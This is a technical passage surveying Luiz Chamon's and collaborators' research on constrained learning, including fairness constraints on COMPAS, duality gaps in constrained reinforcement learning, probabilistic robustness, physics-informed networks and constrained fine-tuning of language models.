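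The experiment in the later paper used average constraints and COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. The recorded rate of reoffending is 45.5% overall and 52.3% for African-Americans, who make up more than half of the sample. Because the records are based on arrests, Chamon and colleagues suspected that sampling bias explained the disparity. They trained a logistic classifier on 80% of the data for 1,000 passes, first without constraints and then requiring the predicted rate for each of four racial groups to be at most one percentage point above the overall predicted rate. These rates jump whenever a prediction flips, so they replaced them with smooth curves in the training step.

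Without constraints, the classifier was right in 68.5% of test cases. It predicted reoffending for 38.4% of people overall, including 52.2% of African-Americans and 24.1% of white people. With the constraints, accuracy was essentially unchanged and the overall predicted rate was 38.9%. The rate for white people rose to 39.8% and that for African-Americans fell to 1.5 percentage points above the average, slightly over the limit used in training.

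The unconstrained classifier more often missed white people who reoffended, while the constrained one more often missed African-Americans who did. Being African-American raised the predicted odds of reoffending by almost 30% in the first classifier and lowered them by 40% in the second. The experiment shows that the method can impose a chosen requirement with little loss of accuracy. Whether equal predicted rates are fair depends on how biased the arrest records are, which the method cannot determine.

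### Whether the final model meets the requirements

The convergence theorem shows that the algorithm estimates the optimal value well, but not that the final network meets the limits. In a toy problem, model A has a loss of 0 and exceeds the limit by 1, while model B has a loss of 1 and is 1 below the limit. The penalised objective is λ for A and 1 − λ for B. The algorithm picks A while λ is below 1/2, which raises λ, and then B, which lowers it again, so it never settles on either model. Choosing between them by coin toss meets the limit on average, but A still exceeds it whenever it is chosen.

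Chamon and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a network drawn at random from all those the algorithm has produced. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) point out in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* that storing all these networks is impractical and that random decisions are hard to explain to the people they affect. In their fairness example, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations shown, even after its accuracy had settled. An engineer who stopped training at an arbitrary iteration would probably get a network that fails some requirement.

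They also explain why the last network often does well in practice. Let φ be the solution of the larger problem over functions, which meets every limit. At the best multipliers, every network that minimises the penalised objective satisfies

(distance between its constraint losses and those of φ)² ≤ 2βMν(1 + Λ)(1 + √(β/κ))²

β and κ are upper and lower bounds on the curvature of the dual function. As the network becomes more flexible, ν shrinks, and the bound on the violation shrinks with the square root of ν, so approximating functions four times as closely halves the bound. The result assumes losses that are convex in the model's output, which excludes limits on predicted rates such as those in the COMPAS experiment. It also doesn't cover a network taken from the middle of a training run.

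Later work has not fully closed this gap. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025), the main theorem on the algorithm again covers the multipliers but not the network, although networks trained with single gradient steps met the constraints in experiments. *AL-CoLe* (2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty for violating the constraints. Once the multipliers converge, the networks approach a solution without averaging or random draws.

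In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (August 2026), Herlock Rahimi, Spyridon Pougkakiotis and Dionysis Kalogerias, Chamon's co-author on the ICASSP prize paper, address the fixed error in near-PACC learning. They trace it to the class of models, which must be large enough for splicing to give a zero duality gap but small enough for sample averages to be reliable. They use kernel models, which can approximate functions in a much larger space, and let the permitted complexity grow slowly with the number of samples. The error in the optimal value then vanishes as data accumulate.

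An error in meeting the constraints may remain, which they call the closure-realization gap. Solving the dual problem gives only a blend of what several models achieve, and the gap measures how far this blend is from anything a single optimal model achieves. The gap is zero if the dual function is smooth at its maximum. In the toy problem, the dual function has a kink at λ = 1/2, where A and B tie. Their guarantee also needs an assumption about how solutions found from samples behave as the samples grow, so it is not established for ordinary neural networks.

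Rahimi and colleagues also object to the claim that earlier sample bounds hold for every distribution. The bounds depend on the margin ξ, a property of the data, so the earlier guarantees are narrower than their definitions suggest. Halving ξ doubles the limit on Λ, and the hospital can't know its margin in advance.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the unknown is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A robot might have to finish a task quickly while keeping its battery charged, with a separate reward for each aim. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain, Chamon and colleagues studied how to maximise one long-run reward while keeping the others above stated levels. They proved that this problem has zero duality gap if the rewards are bounded and some policy exceeds every required level.

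Long-run reward is neither convex nor concave in the policy, so the result is surprising at first. The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted by a factor γ. Total reward is linear in these frequencies, and any mixture of two policies' frequencies belongs to some other policy. In these terms, the problem is a linear programme. Replacing a policy with a neural network that approximates it to within ε changes the frequencies by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. The loss is therefore small for a good network but grows with the time horizon.

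A zero gap still doesn't provide a policy, and Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) gave a simple example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The agent can solve the problem by choosing between its available moves with equal probability, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

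Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 1 at the base, λ₁ at the first site and λ₂ at the second. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, leaving too little for the sites. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays at the first site forever. If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the rewards don't distinguish the right policy from the others. These last weights solve the dual problem, whose value of 1/3 equals the true optimum. The duality gap is therefore zero, but the multipliers don't determine which policy to use.

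Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to update the multipliers after training. They train a policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input, so it learns what to do for many weightings. When the agent is in use, the multiplier for a site rises while the agent spends too little time there and falls while it spends more than required. The multiplier thus tracks the accumulated shortfall, and its changes make the agent switch behaviour. In the example, the agent never followed the equal-probability policy and missed the target in each period of ten steps, but its average over all periods was exactly one third.

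They proved that, over an unlimited run, the agent meets every requirement with probability one and earns a reward within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size for the multipliers and B bounds how far a reward can be from its required level. In a larger simulation with four regions requiring 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. Such guarantees suit monitoring or energy use, where the agent can make up a shortfall later, but are less useful where a single violation does harm.

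The zero-gap theorem also assumes that the environment follows fixed probabilities, even if the agent doesn't know them. Engineers often want a policy that works for a range of possible dynamics, for instance because a robot's parts wear out. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that the gap can then be positive. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and one action moves the agent to the other state with a probability known only to lie in an interval.

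The earlier proof fails because each reward now has its own worst case. One set of dynamics may be worst for the main reward and another for a constraint, so a single set of frequencies no longer describes the policy. Ma and colleagues note that methods based on multipliers might still converge here, and that other researchers have proved a zero gap for a different space of policies. The algorithm Ma and colleagues propose avoids multipliers and works directly on the constrained problem.

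## Methods built on the theory, and his public case for explicit requirements

### Robustness to most disturbances

Strict requirements can greatly reduce accuracy, for example in image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful change to each training image and trains the classifier on the altered image. Robey, Chamon and three colleagues turned this idea into a constraint in their 2021 method, DALE. Their classifiers made far fewer mistakes on altered images but more on unaltered ones.

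In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to be correct on most changes to an image instead of all of them. For each image, they ignore the share ρ of possible changes with the highest losses and minimise the highest loss among the rest. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier may fail on 1% of the random changes to an image.

They prove that this adds little error in a simple case, where a linear classifier separates two bell-shaped clouds of points. The extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values, but it does not shrink if the classifier has to withstand every change. This is because, in high dimensions, a random change points almost entirely in directions that don't affect the answer. For example, a picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values. In that many dimensions, 99%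 of random changes drawn from a ball push a point towards the wrong class by less than about 4% of the ball's radius, while an attacker can push it by the whole radius.

The highest remaining loss is hard to minimise directly, so the algorithm minimises an upper bound on it, the average loss over the worst share ρ of changes. With 100 random changes and ρ = 0.05, this is the average of the five highest losses. Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, or about 3%, in each colour value:

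| Training method | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Correct on at least 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The new method kept almost all the accuracy of ordinary training and did best on random changes. It beat DALE, the best alternative on that measure, by 5.65 points, although the paper's text gives the lead as more than six. The lead was only 1.8 points on photographs of house numbers and 0.2 points on handwritten digits.

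The new classifier did even worse than the ordinary one under attack. A smaller ρ improves accuracy under attack but lowers it on unaltered images. At the settings in the table, the method suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise, and does not protect against an attacker.

### Requirements that conflict

A designer may set limits that no model can meet at the same time. For example, if we add the requirement x ≤ 0 to the earlier problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, no value of x satisfies both constraints, and the multipliers grow without bound.

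Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let the method loosen each limit by an amount uᵢ ≥ 0, at a cost h(u) that the user chooses:

minimise E₀[ℓ₀(f(x), y)] + h(u)

subject to Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(f(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ + uᵢ for i = 1, …, m

With h(u) = 10(u₁² + u₂²), the toy problem has the solution x = 0.48, which loosens the two requirements by 0.52 and 0.48. Dividing h by 100 lowers x to 0.08, because the method then gives up most of the first requirement to reduce x².

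At the solution, the marginal cost of loosening a limit equals its multiplier, so the requirements that are hardest to meet are loosened most. The algorithm needs only one extra step, which raises uᵢ, the amount by which limit i is loosened, while the multiplier exceeds the marginal cost and lowers it otherwise.

One experiment used federated learning, in which clients such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Hounie and colleagues required each client's loss to be at most slightly above the average. This is hard for clients with many examples from rare classes, and the method loosened their limits most. To compare the method with strict constraints, they ranked the clients by accuracy under each and compared the accuracies at each rank. On pictures of clothing, accuracy was higher with the loosened limits at 92% to 94% of the ranks, by at most 4.8 points, but the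 largest drop was 23.3 points. On CIFAR-10, it was higher at 77% to 79% of the ranks, by at most 2.1 points, and the largest drop was 10 points.

Hounie and colleagues intended to sacrifice outliers for the benefit of the majority. But if the requirement is meant to protect clients with unusual data, the method sacrifices those same clients.

Resilient learning is more convincing when the designer doesn't know which requirements suit the data. In a second experiment, a handwritten-digit classifier had to withstand rotation, shifting and scaling, although each dataset contained only one kind of variation. On shifted digits, strict constraints reduced accuracy from 94.64% to 93.74%, while the resilient version reached 95.21%. On fully rotated digits, the resilient version reached 95.38%, well below the 97.78% of Augerino, a method designed to learn such symmetries.

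The user still has to choose the cost h. If h is linear and the model doesn't do better than any limit requires, the method is equivalent to using penalties with fixed weights, which constrained learning was supposed to replace. A quadratic cost avoids this because it rises faster the more a limit is loosened.

### Physical laws as constraints

A differential equation, such as one for heat or fluid flow, must hold at every point in space and time. A physics-informed neural network learns a solution by minimising a weighted sum of two average errors. One measures how much the network violates the equation at sampled points, and the other measures how far it is from the known values at the boundary.

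In *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning*, Moro and Chamon (2024) argue that this is the wrong problem whatever the weights, because a low average error can hide a region where the equation fails. They prove that a function is a weak solution if its squared error averages zero under every square-integrable distribution of points. A weak solution satisfies the equation when both sides are multiplied by any suitable test function and integrated. For a first-order equation, the proof works in up to three space dimensions. Because of this result, they minimise the worst-case boundary error, subject to a limit on the worst-case error in the equation. Their algorithm samples more points where the network violates the equation most, and a multiplier adjusts the weight of those violations.

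They compared this method with ordinary physics-informed training and with R3, which also concentrates on points with large errors but keeps the weights fixed. The table gives the average relative error over ten runs:

| Equation | Ordinary | R3 | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, speed 30 | 1.17% | 0.999% | 0.971% |
| Convection, speed 50 | 56.5% | 29.0% | 3.74% |
| Reaction–diffusion, easier case | 0.745% | 0.736% | 1.82% |
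| Reaction–diffusion, harder case | 79.6% | 0.665% | 0.762% |
| Eikonal (travel times of a wave) | 87.1% | 85.5% | 9.95% |

Constrained training was far better on two of the hard problems, but on the easier reaction–diffusion problem its error was more than twice that of the other methods. It also took about five times as much computation. The choice of points matters as much as the constraint. With a fixed set of points, constrained training also failed on convection at speed 30 until Moro and Chamon added the known period of the solution as another constraint.

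The extra computation is worthwhile when one network learns a whole family of equations. For convection at speeds from 1 to 30, ordinary training matched the constrained network only when it used 30 separate speeds, which required six times as many evaluations of the equation per pass. For a family of Helmholtz equations, which describe waves, constrained training took 31.1 hours. In that time, a conventional finite-element solver, at 4.3 minutes per solution, could have solved fewer than 440 equations. The trained network solved 10,000 in four minutes, with an average error of 0.013 against the solver's 0.036. Moro and Chamon concede that a neural network may not be the best choice for a single equation.

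The experimental evidence is stronger than the theory for nonlinear equations. Standard duality applies to linear equations such as convection because the squared error is convex in the solution. The error is not convex for the eikonal equation, which is nonlinear, and the splicing argument fails because the equation involves derivatives.

Moro and Chamon also trained networks on known solutions, limiting the error on each solution instead of the average error. For the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the test error fell from 4.29% to 3.31% at the highest viscosity and from 27.6% to 26.0% at the lowest. In 2025, Chamon published papers that extended the approach to equality constraints and to symmetries that hold only approximately.

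### Requirements for every data point

In *Everywhere Learning* (2026), Boero and colleagues developed a theory for limits on individual examples. Each example has its own multiplier, which at the optimum equals the sensitivity of the best loss to that example's limit, divided by the probability of drawing the example. Hard, rare examples therefore have large multipliers, and they cause trouble because the training sample may not contain any of them.

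They illustrate this with a one-dimensional problem: choose θ to minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x between 0 and 1. The answer is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. A learner with only N samples of x will choose the smallest. If x is evenly distributed, this is about 1/N, which is close to the right answer. But if the probability of a value below x is e^(−1/x) for small x, the smallest sample is about 1/log N, which is 0.14 for a thousand samples and 0.07 for a million.

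With a thousand samples, the learner's θ breaks the limit for only about one point in a thousand, and its loss is about 0.73, below the true optimum of 1. This result satisfies the 2020 definition of PACC learning, a weakness that Boero and colleagues criticise.

Their remedy is to clip the multipliers so that none exceeds a number γ. The sampling error in the dual value then has a bound that grows with γ and shrinks with more samples. Clipping is equivalent to letting each point exceed its limit with a penalty of γ per unit of excess. On noisy samples of a sine wave, clipping loosened the limits at a small fraction of the points and produced a smoother curve that generalised better.

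Clipping can also loosen many limits. In the one-dimensional problem with x evenly distributed, it gives θ = 2/(2 + γ), which violates the limit at two thirds of the points when γ = 1 and still at a tenth of them when γ = 18. Clipping makes the estimate more reliable, but the problem being estimated no longer enforces the requirement everywhere.

The main experiment concerned agentic workflows, in which several language-model agents with different roles work on a task together. Boero and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a given workflow would solve a given programming task. Most tasks came from a collection called MBPP. Far fewer came from another, HumanEval, and ordinary training did worse on those. The constrained network had to keep its loss below a limit on every example. The multipliers were larger for HumanEval, as the theory predicts.

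With clipping at γ = 1, the test loss on HumanEval was 11.2% lower than with ordinary training, and accuracy was 10.0% higher in relative terms. On MBPP, the loss was 41.1% higher but accuracy was only 0.7% lower, presumably because the network became less confident about answers it still got right. Without clipping, almost every test example had a loss below 1.5, so the network gave the correct answer a probability of at least 22%. These are useful gains for a neglected group of examples, but they come from a single prediction task.

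### Language models

Chamon has done little work on language models. Boero and colleagues describe how to fine-tune a language model under pointwise constraints, by keeping it as close as possible to the original while requiring a minimum probability for the correct response to each new example. They present this as an application of the theory, but their experiment is on workflows instead.

Two papers from Ribeiro's group build on the approach he developed with Chamon, who is not an author of either. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025), by Zhang, Li, Hounie, Bastani, Ding and Ribeiro, treats alignment as maximising one reward while keeping other measures within limits. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro followed it with *Every Sample Counts* (2026), on fine-tuning with pointwise constraints. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026)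 applies resilient learning to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer must reduce the loss by a given fraction, unless the benefit of loosening that requirement outweighs the drawbacks.

Other groups have also put constraints on language models. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model on a task while requiring it to meet an application's needs. It uses logarithmic barriers, penalty terms that grow without bound as the model approaches a limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) maximises the reward of a model's outputs while keeping a measure such as harmfulness below a threshold. Its multiplier method trains two models where some earlier methods needed three, and the paper proves bounds on how far the result can violate the threshold.

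All these methods act during training. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that alignment training makes bad outputs less likely but doesn't check any particular output, so developers still need external checks. This applies to constrained training too, because a PACC guarantee allows a model to violate a pointwise limit on a fraction ε of the data. With ε = 0.001, a system that answers a million questions could break the limit a thousand times.

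### The case for explicit requirements

Chamon has made much the same public argument since 2022. When he arrived in Stuttgart that October, he told the University of Stuttgart that he wanted data-driven systems to follow "user requirements such as fairness, robustness, or smoothness". He said such systems are "weak, fragile" without solid theory. A year later, in *Learning under requirements*, he described existing systems as prone to "tampering, unsafe behavior, and biased, prejudiced actions" because learning does not incorporate requirements organically. He wanted to replace "objective-centric" learning with "constraint-driven" learning.

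Chamon (2024) gave his diagnosis in the slides for a later talk, *learning under requirements*: "Learning is doing exactly what we asked for." The hospital in the earlier example had asked only for a low average error. He called constrained learning "the right tool" for the problem, then changed this to "a good tool" on the next slide. The slides are dated 10 March 2024, but they cite the differential equations paper as a 2025 publication, so he probably gave the talk in 2025.

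Chamon gave an interview about his Hi! PARIS research in July 2025. In his NeurIPS keynote that December, he called for "engineered intelligence that explicitly does what we want" instead of intelligence that is supposed to emerge from data. He used the same words in his February 2026 seminar. In these talks and statements, he takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI or on regulation.

His practical objection to penalties is that their weights are hard to choose. A limit is also easier to interpret. A hospital can explain to its patients why it chose a maximum error of 5%, but not why it chose a weight of 7. The mathematical difference between penalties and constraints is smaller than the talk of a new paradigm suggests. Hounie and colleagues acknowledge that the two are equivalent for convex problems, and that a similar result holds for sufficiently expressive networks. In those cases,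 constrained learning's main advantage is that it finds the weights automatically.

The phrase "what we want" does not specify who chooses the requirements, but in Chamon's papers the designer or the user does. The choice can have serious consequences, as in the COMPAS experiment, where equalising predicted rates changed which group suffered more of the errors. Hounie and colleagues accept that requirements are hard to specify in advance, because designers know little about the data and can often see the effect on performance only after training. They adjust the limits during training, but somebody still has to decide how heavily to penalise loosening them. The multipliers measure how much performance is lost to each requirement, but not whether the requirement is worth that loss.

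A requirement also has to be measurable. Moro and Chamon say that their method can incorporate any knowledge expressible as a statistical loss. The period of a wave is easy to express this way, but a requirement such as "do not mislead the user" is much harder. A developer would need human raters or another model to score the answers, and the constraint would then apply to the score. By Chamon's diagnosis, the system would learn exactly what the developer asked for, including any flaws in the scoring.

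*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) instead proposes inferring safety constraints in ordinary language from demonstrations. Its only experiment so far is a proof of concept in a text-based navigation environment. Chamon and his co-authors address limits set at the wrong level by relaxing them, but this does not help if the loss measures the wrong thing.
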